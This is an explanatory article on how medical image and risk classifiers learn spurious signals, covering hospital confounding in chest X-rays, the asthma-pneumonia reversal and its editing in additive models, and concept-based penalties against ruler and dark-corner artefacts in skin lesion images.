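# Removing reliance on spurious signals in medical classifiers, and what it does for reliability across hospitals

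## How medical classifiers come to rely on the wrong signals

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns the estimated probability of a diagnosis. Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers collect images already labelled with a diagnosis, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels, without anyone writing rules for recognising a disease such as pneumonia.

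A classifier's outputs can match the labels even when it relies on the wrong signals. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, a network can score well by detecting rulers. A signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease is called a shortcut, or spurious signal. Researchers have tried many interventions, which are changes to a model, its training or its outputs meant to stop it from using shortcuts. They usually hope the model will then be more reliable at hospitals that supplied no training data, but this is harder to check than it sounds.

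### What training optimises

At each training step, the network receives a batch of labelled images and computes a probability for each, and a loss function converts the gap between probabilities and labels into one number. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which gives each image a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 for a right answer at 90% confidence and 4.6 for a wrong answer at 99% confidence (*p* = 0.01). The training procedure calculates how the average loss would change with each parameter, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. This method, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or ordinary training, minimises average error but does nothing to stop the network from relying on shortcuts.

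The average loss does not measure whether a classifier uses anatomy. Any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss gains influence, whether it comes from a lung or from a metal letter in the corner of the film. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same source can show whether a network is using shape, location or the number of white pixels.

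When a shortcut and a real sign of disease are both available, the network tends to learn the easier one first. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient that each image contributes at the network's raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Once an easy signal has brought *p* to 0.98 on most images, those images contribute almost nothing further to training, so the network doesn't learn the subtler signs in them. *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) calls this mechanism gradient starvation.

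### Where medical data acquire shortcuts

Medical datasets are mostly by-products of care, so they are not random samples of patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of skin cancer. A firm label needs a biopsy, and doctors biopsy only lesions that already look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general. A research team may train a model on high-resolution brain scans, mainly from older patients, and then hope to use it on scans from ordinary machines and patients of all ages. Labels may also depend on information missing from the image, as when a radiologist's report draws on blood tests.

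A confounder is a factor linked to both the image and the label, such as hospital, scanner or patient sex. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) sorts the resulting biases by cause into disparities of prevalence (a disease is more common in one group of patients), presentation (it looks different in that group) and annotation (it is labelled differently). Prevalence matters most for the cases in the following sections. If one scanner serves the intensive care ward, for example, any feature peculiar to its images will predict serious illness.

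Treatment also leaves visible traces in medical images. A chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung, appears on X-rays of patients who have already been diagnosed. In dermatology, *Ensuring medical AI safety* cites sticking plasters that appear mainly beside harmless lesions, so a model associates a plaster with a benign diagnosis.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

A key early example from radiology is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

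A network trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai films reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on films from Indiana. AUROC is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and below 0.5 healthy cases tend to score higher. The Indiana evaluation is an external test, meaning it used data from a hospital that supplied no training data.

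On the in-house test, the pooled network scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, about the same as networks trained at each hospital separately (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling therefore hardly improved its ability to find pneumonia within either hospital. Its 0.931 on the full test depended on comparisons between patients from different hospitals. About nine in ten of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of the others from the NIH, so a model could score well just by ranking Mount Sinai patients higher. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that gave each film its hospital's average pneumonia rate without using the image, which scored 0.861.

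A second network, trained only to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left and right helped but were not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency department films from inpatient films without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, and the researchers noticed the visible differences only when they later examined the films by hand.

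The evidence so far shows only that a network could rely on the wrong signals. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score dropped to 0.641. This is the strongest part of the study, because the number of patients and the overall disease rate stayed fixed.

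The 0.641 is imprecise because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia films, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Labelling also differed between hospitals, as the software used to label Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only raised the possibility. Pooling inflated the original network's in-house score but didn't demonstrably harm its performance elsewhere. In Indiana it scored 0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks, though the intervals were wide.

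In a larger follow-up, *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did find damage. They trained networks on four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, first on one hospital's data and then with a second hospital added. They divided the test patients into four groups (diseased and healthy, at each hospital) and tracked accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on hospital alone would classify correctly and fell for the rest, as expected if the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. The signal is also easy to pick up. From the central 8 × 8 pixels of a film, a network identified which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

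### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from 2022 to 2025 that had tested a diagnostic model both in-house and externally. Six of 342 records qualified, all on CT or MRI. The median loss of AUROC was small, about 0.03, but the specificity of one model for neck fractures fell from 94% to 70% when a new team applied it to older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. That is an increase from six to 30 false alarms per hundred people without a fracture. AUROC can miss such a change because it measures only how well a model ranks patients, and the ranking can stay the same when every score rises and more patients cross the alarm threshold.

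Suleman and colleagues treat falling specificity as a general pattern, but their table supports this only weakly. Of the four studies that reported specificity at both sites, it rose in two, fell by one point in another, and fell by a large amount only in the neck fracture study. None of the six studies followed patients prospectively.

An earlier and much larger review, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), reported bleaker results across 86 algorithms. About 81% did worse on external data, 49% lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24% lost at least 0.10. The external datasets were typically small, the tasks varied too much to pool the results, and Yu and colleagues could not rule out publication bias. These findings suggest that small losses are normal and that large ones are common enough to worry about.

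When a classifier does worse at an external site, the drop alone is not enough to identify the cause, and its size depends on the comparison used. *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* (Pooch, Ballester and Barros, 2019) trained one network on each of four chest X-ray collections and tested each network on all four. The network trained on NIH films averaged an AUROC of 0.834 on NIH films and 0.682 on films from Stanford, an apparent loss of 0.15. But the network trained on Stanford films reached only 0.804 on those same films, so some of the gap reflects a harder test or noisier labels. The Stanford network also did slightly better on Spanish films (0.816) than on Stanford films. Shortcuts may contribute to all of these differences, but the differences do not measure how much the networks rely on them.

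### A worked example with three hospitals

Suppose a true finding, such as a shadow in the lung, gives the right answer for 80% of patients at every hospital. The images also contain a marker with no medical meaning, which agrees with the label for 95% of patients at hospital A, 50% at B and 5% at C. The training data come from A, and half the patients there have the disease.

If the marker and the finding err independently, the marker multiplies the odds of disease by 95/5 = 19 and the finding multiplies them by 80/20 = 4. The marker therefore outweighs the finding whenever the two disagree. Ordinary training favors the most accurate rule at A, which is to follow the marker every time, and the finding affects only how confident the model is. An intervention that removes the marker leaves a model that follows the finding.

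| Hospital | Accuracy following the marker | Accuracy following the finding | Effect of dropping the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| B | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| C | 5% | 80% | +75 points |

The intervention reduces accuracy at A, so a team that tests only there will conclude that it did harm. Dropping the marker improves accuracy at any hospital where the marker agrees with the label for fewer than 80% of patients, and makes no difference at exactly 80%. The original model's confidence is not a reliable guide to its accuracy across hospitals. When marker and finding agree, the model assigns about 99% probability to its answer (odds of 76 to 1), and at A it is right that often. At C, the two agree and are right for 4% of patients, and agree and are wrong for 19%, so an answer given with the same confidence is correct about one time in six.

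*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes almost exactly this experiment with handwritten digits. The digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time, while its colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. This is a reversed test set, meaning that the link between shortcut and label is the opposite of that in training. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network that saw only greyscale images scored about 73% on both.

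### Representations and concepts

Many interventions work inside the network. As an image passes through the network, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations. The latent representation is the list that the network's last layers turn into a prediction. A concept is a property that a person can name and that a model represents internally, such as "ruler" or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs).

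*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find a concept, such as a ruler, in a network's activations. The method runs images with and without rulers through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. It then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the ruler images.

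An image's score for the concept is the projection of its activation *a* onto the CAV *v*. If *v* has length 1, the score is the dot product *a* · *v*. For example, in a layer with only two numbers, *a* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A high score means that the image lies far out on the ruler side, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on the ruler. To test that, Kim and colleagues measured how much the output for a class changes when the activation moves a small step along *v*.

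A network can encode which hospital its data came from without using that information to predict disease. Compton and colleagues found that when networks were trained to detect disease at a single hospital, a simple classifier could still identify hospitals almost perfectly from the networks' representations, including hospitals absent from the training data. Because the training data came from only one hospital, hospital identity could not have predicted the label, so the networks could not have learned it as a shortcut. Information about a confounder that can still be read from the latent representation after an intervention is called leakage. Leakage is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the intervention failed.

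Concept activation vectors (CAVs) have weaknesses. Any two sets of images will yield a CAV, even sets chosen at random, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different comparison images, and kept only concepts with consistent results. Related concepts also tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions, so suppressing a shortcut can also suppress something medically valid.

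A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the architecture instead of searching for them afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the classifier into two functions. The first, *g*, maps the image to scores for named concepts, and the second, *f*, maps only those scores to the label. For knee X-rays, the paper used ten concepts from radiologists' grading practice, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The best versions predicted the severity of arthritis with a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for a standard network. A person can overwrite a concept score and see how the prediction changes. A hospital's metal token is not among the concepts, so *f* cannot use it directly, but *g* is a trained network and can learn to score "bone spur" from the wrong pixels. Koh and colleagues point out that a skewed test set would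 hide this error.

### Where to intervene, and to what end

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. In the 47 comparisons where pooling the hospitals' data had hurt performance, this balancing improved on plain pooling 45 times, but only 33 of those 45 models beat the one trained at a single hospital. Where pooling had helped, balancing reduced performance in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discards data.

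A second option is to change the training objective. *Invariant Risk Minimization* adds a penalty for predictors that do not hold equally well across the training sets. On the coloured digits, this raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9% but lowered training accuracy from 87.4% to 70.8%, a trade-off like the one at hospital A. After training, one can alter the latent representation, for instance along a CAV, or leave it unchanged and refit only the last layer so that it gives the shortcut no weight. The last option is to adjust the output. Most remedies have targeted the representation, whereas *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats the problem as one of correcting probabilities for groups with different disease rates, such as patients with and without a chest drain. Later interventions need less retraining, which matters to a hospital that has bought a finished model.

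"Removing a shortcut" can refer to different aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. The narrowest aim is for the model to use the shortcut less, which researchers can check by adding a ruler to an image and seeing whether the prediction changes. A more demanding aim is for accuracy to hold up when the link between shortcut and label changes, as it does at hospitals B and C. A network that no longer responds to the metal token on a chest X-ray may still fail to meet this second aim, since dozens of other regions of the film identify the hospital just as well.

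Working at a new hospital is an even broader requirement, because the scanner, the patients and the labelling habits all change at once. The assumption that the true finding is right for 80% of patients everywhere may be false. A model can also succeed at a new hospital while relying on its shortcut. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that detects collapsed lungs from the presence of chest tubes might generalise well, since hospitals everywhere insert them, but still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis.

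Pohjonen and colleagues found that a classifier can improve on data from elsewhere while still relying on spurious signals. They added a penalty on large raw scores, intended to counter gradient starvation, and their prostate cancer networks gained 9.5 percentage points of accuracy on tissue slides from another medical centre. The penalty also improved their COVID-19 radiograph models' scores on external data, but those models still exploited where a film came from. The researchers attribute this second improvement to a general tolerance of changes in image quality.

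## Asthma and pneumonia risk: editing a model that can be read

Shortcuts also occur in models that use tables of patient data, where they can be easier to find than in images. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, which comes from a large US project in the mid-1990s. The project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another method, which produced readable if-then rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

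The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to fix this, such as dropping the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about other patterns the networks had learned that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safer than they are. The team chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, although its AUROC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could correct that by changing one weight.

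### A real pattern, created by treatment

The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in the talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The label shows who died after treatment, but an admissions decision depends on who would die without it. A hospital that followed the model would send asthmatic patients home and withhold the care that kept their death rate low. Asthma is a shortcut because it predicts survival in the data but isn't evidence of a milder illness. The same pattern may be harmless for another purpose. Caruana calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to forecast what happens under usual care.

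This pattern was not limited to one hospital. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the pneumonia records, which cover 78 hospitals in 23 US states. After adjusting for the other recorded variables, they found that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds.

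Lengerich and colleagues found similar reversals in intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Patients with a blood sodium above 155 mEq/L, which is dangerously high, died less often than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Doctors use fluids to correct sodium more often once it reaches about 150. For creatinine, a marker of kidney failure, the reversal grew stronger in the most recent records, which they link to heavier use of continuous dialysis in the sickest patients. If they are right, better treatment makes this kind of shortcut worse. But the evidence is observational, and they say only prospective studies could settle the cause.

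### A score made of separate curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes a few terms for pairs of variables:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that turns one variable, such as age, into a number of points, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid that does the same for a pair of variables. Training first fits the single-variable curves, using many small decision trees, and then selects pairs that explain the remaining error.

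In the pneumonia data, 10.9% of patients died, which corresponds to a constant of about −2.1. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points. If every other term is zero, the total is −1.75 and the predicted risk is 15%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to about 32% or more. An asthma term that cuts the odds by 20% subtracts 0.22, which would lower the risk for the 86-year-old without a fever from 15% to 12%. A clinician can see each contribution on a graph and change one without affecting the others.

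The dataset had 14,199 patients, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing, each described by 46 variables. The final model had 56 terms, one for each variable and ten for pairs of variables. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce accuracy on this problem, although all the methods were close. Caruana cautions that additive models do not match deep networks on raw pixels, so work on images needs other readable designs, such as concept bottleneck models.

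### Flattening a term or leaving the variable out

In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues say this can be repaired by setting the asthma term to zero or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. The redrawn term is more medically plausible, but the records contain too few asthmatic patients who went without prompt care to estimate the right value.

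Leaving asthma out before training can distort the risk the model assigns to related variables, such as wheezing. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and only two variables, asthma and wheezing. To keep the arithmetic easy, the terms add percentage points of risk instead of log-odds. Patients with neither condition have a 10% death rate. Wheezing adds 3 points, and asthma subtracts 5 because of the treatment it triggers. Most patients who wheeze have asthma.

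| Patient group | Number | Death rate in the records | Prediction with asthma flattened after training | Prediction with asthma left out before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,600 | 10% | 9% | 9.75% |
| Wheezing only | 400 | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Asthma only | 400 | 5% | 9% | 9.75% |
| Both | 1,600 | 8% | 12% | 9% |

A model trained on both asthma and wheezing reproduces the death rates in the records. Flattening its asthma term leaves the 3 points for wheezing unchanged. The constant still includes the average effect of asthma, −1 point (−5 points for a fifth of patients), so the model predicts a 9% risk of death for patients who don't wheeze and 12% for those who do.

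A model trained without the asthma variable can only compare patients who wheeze with patients who don't. The death rate is lower among the 2,000 who wheeze (9%, compared with 9.75% among the others) because most of them have asthma and received intensive treatment. Wheezing therefore appears to protect patients, as asthma did before. The model again predicts a below-average risk for an asthmatic patient who wheezes, but it no longer has an asthma term that would reveal the error.

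The model trained without asthma is worse than the edited one but looks better in in-house testing, as the worse model did with the marker at hospital A. Its AUROC against the recorded deaths is 0.507, compared with 0.493 for the edited model.

This is why Caruana advises keeping suspect variables in during training and removing their effects afterwards. Economists face the same problem with legally forbidden variables such as race, because when these are left out, postcodes and credit scores pick up their effects. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that eliminates these proxy effects and keeps more accuracy than banning the proxies would.

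There is also a case for excluding asthma from the model. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) considers models trained on a stand-in for the outcome that matters. It shows that a variable should be excluded if, given the other variables, its correlations with the stand-in and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Asthma seems to meet this condition, with death after treatment as the stand-in for death without it. But the rule only compares including a variable with excluding it, and editing the model after training is a third option. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives a fourth, which is to add another variable closely correlated with asthma and retrain, in the hope that the asthma term will then show a raised risk.

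Flattening the asthma curve also has limits, because it removes only what the model attributed to asthma. If patients who wheezed without an asthma diagnosis also got early treatment, the wheezing curve would still reflect that treatment. The same predictions can also come from a strong asthma curve or from a weak one and a strong pair term, so an editor who flattens the curve has to check any pair that includes asthma.

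### GAM Changer

For years, editing such a model meant writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a browser tool that lets users select part of a curve and drag, flatten or smooth it, or force it to rise steadily. The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit, shows which kinds of patients the edit affects, and keeps a history so that users can undo changes.

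In one session, the group edited a pneumonia model trained on the same 14,199 patients, with a physician advising. They deleted the asthma effect, which they called conservative because asthma arguably ought to raise the risk. They also smoothed a jump in risk between ages 86 and 87, and raised the curve for patients over 100, whom the model had scored like people 30 years younger. The last edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Of the 28 patients it affected in the sample, two who had survived moved into the high-risk class.

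In another session, a physician edited a model that predicted which children would need treatment for sepsis, trained on 26,564 patients at a large hospital. The model's original risk curve for temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors waited to see whether fever medicine would work before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings. Many of these readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician considered a false alarm safer than a missed case.

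These edits rest on clinical judgement, and the accuracy measurements are a weak test of them. The tool computed accuracy on 5,000 randomly chosen training patients, whose labels reflect the same treatment effects that the edits were meant to remove. For the sepsis model, the label itself was whether a child had received treatment. Wang and colleagues accept that accuracy is a secondary measure here. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time.

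In their formal user study, seven data scientists each spent about an hour with a loan model and rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use. They disagreed about what to edit. Five thought one odd-looking stretch of a curve made sense, yet two of those five changed it anyway. One participant worried that anybody could add whatever relationship they wanted.

### Reviewing a whole model

Reviewing every term in a model is harder than deleting one already known to be a problem. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected an additive model from the University Hospital Münster in Germany. The model predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. They reviewed 85 terms in four hours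 and removed 18.

Five of the 18 removed terms concerned a blood-clotting test whose procedure the hospital had changed in 2019, so the old curves no longer applied. Another five were the pair terms, which nobody could interpret. The AUROC on later patients rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the removals, and Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that inspection improved generalisation. But the model had scored 0.681 before they added the pair terms, so removing the other 13 terms made almost no difference to AUROC. The reviewers kept 15 terms in which they had noted problems, and the researchers expect that another team would remove a different set.

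Auditors can now also find a reversed risk factor by querying a model, without reading its curves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models of stroke outcomes, some additive and some not. In some of the models, the flaw was a reversal of an established risk factor's effect. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit made-up patients and see the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

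Of the language model's 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance, mostly because they described real but small steps in a curve. Fifteen percent of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. Still, the audit's result weakens the 1990s argument that nobody could know what else a neural network had learned. An additive model keeps its advantage in repair, which the audit did not attempt.

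### Tests at other hospitals

None of these studies took an edited additive model and tested it unchanged at another hospital. Hegselmann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.760 in an external validation on records from Boston, but they retrained the model on the Boston data. The result shows that the chosen variables are useful there too, but not how well the model edited in Münster would have performed.

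The study that comes closest to a test across hospitals constrained the model during training instead of editing it. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied 435 bladder cancer patients from a trial at 51 UK sites. The cancer came back in 45% of patients with the earliest stage of tumour but 28% of those with the next stage, probably because doctors treated advanced tumours more aggressively. The researchers trained a large set of decision trees to predict recurrence. When they changed each patient's data to make the tumour one stage worse, the predicted risk fell in 74% of cases.

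Abbas and colleagues retrained the model with a rule that predicted risk can never fall as any of seven variables, including tumour stage, gets worse. This removed every reversal. When they held out groups of sites in turn, the AUROC was 0.721 both with and without the rule. The constrained model hardly used stage any more, and other variables made up for the lost accuracy. The team considers this correct, and had excluded composite variables that encoded stage. But it resembles what happened to wheezing in the table, and some of the remaining variables may now carry part of the treatment effect.

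An unchanged AUROC at held-out sites means that the constraint did not reduce discrimination there. It is not evidence that patients would be safer, because doctors at those sites presumably also gave more treatment for more advanced tumours. The pneumonia model has the same problem. Asthma, like chest tubes in the detection of collapsed lungs, would remain predictive at every hospital that treats asthmatic patients promptly, so the unedited model would score better in an external test there. To measure the benefit of the edit, researchers would need outcomes for asthmatic patients who did not get this prompt care, and Caruana notes that collecting such data on purpose would be unethical.

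## Skin cancer images: telling a model to ignore rulers and dark corners

The pneumonia model had a separate curve for asthma that an editor could flatten, but a network that classifies photographs of moles has no separate term for rulers. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) created one by converting the network's latent representation into a short list of concept scores, some clinical and some for suspected shortcuts. They then trained new final layers with a penalty for using the scores the model was meant to ignore.

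### Artefacts in skin images

Much of the research on this problem uses public images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), most of them taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that doctors hold against the skin. Besides rulers, these images often have dark corners, where the lens blocks light at the edge of the sensor. The shape of the dark corners differs between devices, so it indirectly identifies the clinic, as *CAMEO* (2026) explains. Models can also link rulers with benign lesions, as Yan and colleagues' network did in the ISIC images they used. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) list hair, ink, rulers and dark edges among the defects of the ISIC 2019 collection, and they have built a cleaned version.

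A network can do surprisingly well without seeing the lesion. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) gradually removed meaningful information from the images and measured how well networks still performed. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) give the figures in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*. The AUROC was 0.863 for whole images and 0.711 with a black box over the lesion that hid at least 70% of the image. Also replacing the remaining background with the average training image lowered it to 0.598. Much of the performance without the lesion had therefore come from the background, which contains ordinary skin as well as artefacts.

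### From heatmaps to named concepts

Yan and colleagues first look for shortcuts that a trained network might be using. For each image in a sample, they use Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction. They apply a Fourier transform, which re-expresses each heatmap as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then attach the original image and shrink the result. A clustering algorithm groups similar cases, and a person inspects the groups and names the meaningful ones.

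They tried this on a network that scored an AUROC of 0.864 on ISIC's 2020 test images. The clusters suggested that the network often predicted melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, from dark corners, dark borders, hairs or air bubbles under the lens. It often predicted a benign lesion from dark borders or rulers. The algorithm only finds recurring patterns, so a person has to decide which are medically irrelevant.

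The next step is to learn a CAV for each concept from 70 images with it and 70 without. The concepts were five artefacts and 12 clinical features, such as irregular streaks and a blue-white veil over the lesion. On held-out images, the CAVs for the artefacts were right every time, while those for the clinical features were right 62.5% to 77.5% of the time. The artefacts, which the model is supposed to ignore, are therefore the clearest signals available to the new final layers.

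An accurate CAV does not prove that a model relies on an artefact. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) used ISIC 2019 images to show how such a CAV can mislead an audit. They trained a network on images without a particular artefact, then audited it on images in which that artefact often accompanied melanoma. CAV-based methods still assigned importance to the artefact. Yan and colleagues' evidence of reliance comes instead from the heatmaps and from test images without the artefact.

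Projecting an image's latent representation onto the 17 CAVs gives 17 scores, which are the only input to the new final layers. Yan and colleagues used a "logic layer" here, which gives each concept an importance based on the size of the weights leading out of it, multiplies each score by its importance, and passes the results to ordinary layers. Rounding the scores and importances to 0 or 1 turns the model into readable if-then rules. The researchers tried to make the model ignore rulers through these importances, but it kept using the ruler score, so they penalised the gradient instead.

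### The "right for the right reasons" penalty

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the penalty and cites the asthma rule as an example of the problem. Its version works on pixels. Let *x*ₙ𝒹 be the brightness of pixel *d* in image *n*, and *p*ₙₖ the network's probability for class *k*. If the pixel changes by a small amount δ, ln *p*ₙₖ changes by about δ × ∂ ln *p*ₙₖ/∂*x*ₙ𝒹, so when that derivative is zero, a small change to the pixel barely affects the prediction.

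A person marks the irrelevant pixels with a mask *A*, where *A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if the pixel should not matter and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

Σₙ −ln *p*ₙ(correct class) + λ Σₙ Σ𝒹 (*A*ₙ𝒹 · ∂/∂*x*ₙ𝒹 Σₖ ln *p*ₙₖ)²

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second squares the derivative at every marked pixel, so positive and negative values can't cancel, and λ sets how much this counts.

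With two classes, the sum of the two log-probabilities is ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*), where *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and *s* is the raw score. Its derivative with respect to *s* is 1 − 2*p*, so each marked pixel contributes (1 − 2*p*)² × (∂*s*/∂*x*)² to the second term. The penalty is strongest when the network is confident and disappears at *p* = 0.5.

Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels rather than enlarging those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be. It may be small when a case is clear-cut.

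They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. The same network scored 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares, and the penalty restored test accuracy to that level.

Choosing λ is difficult. Researchers usually pick the value that does best on held-out validation images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, models that use it will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equally large. When they raised it much further, the network did no better than guessing.

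To get the concept form, replace each pixel with a concept score *c*ₙⱼ and the mask with a table of instructions *H*:

λ Σₙ Σⱼ (*H*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*c*ₙⱼ Σₖ ln *p*ₙₖ)²

To forbid dark corners, a user puts 1 in the dark-corner column for every image and 0 everywhere else. One instruction covers the whole dataset, and nobody has to outline artefacts in thousands of photographs. (Yan and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm. If their outputs are probabilities, these always sum to 1 and the gradient is always zero, so the version here keeps it.)

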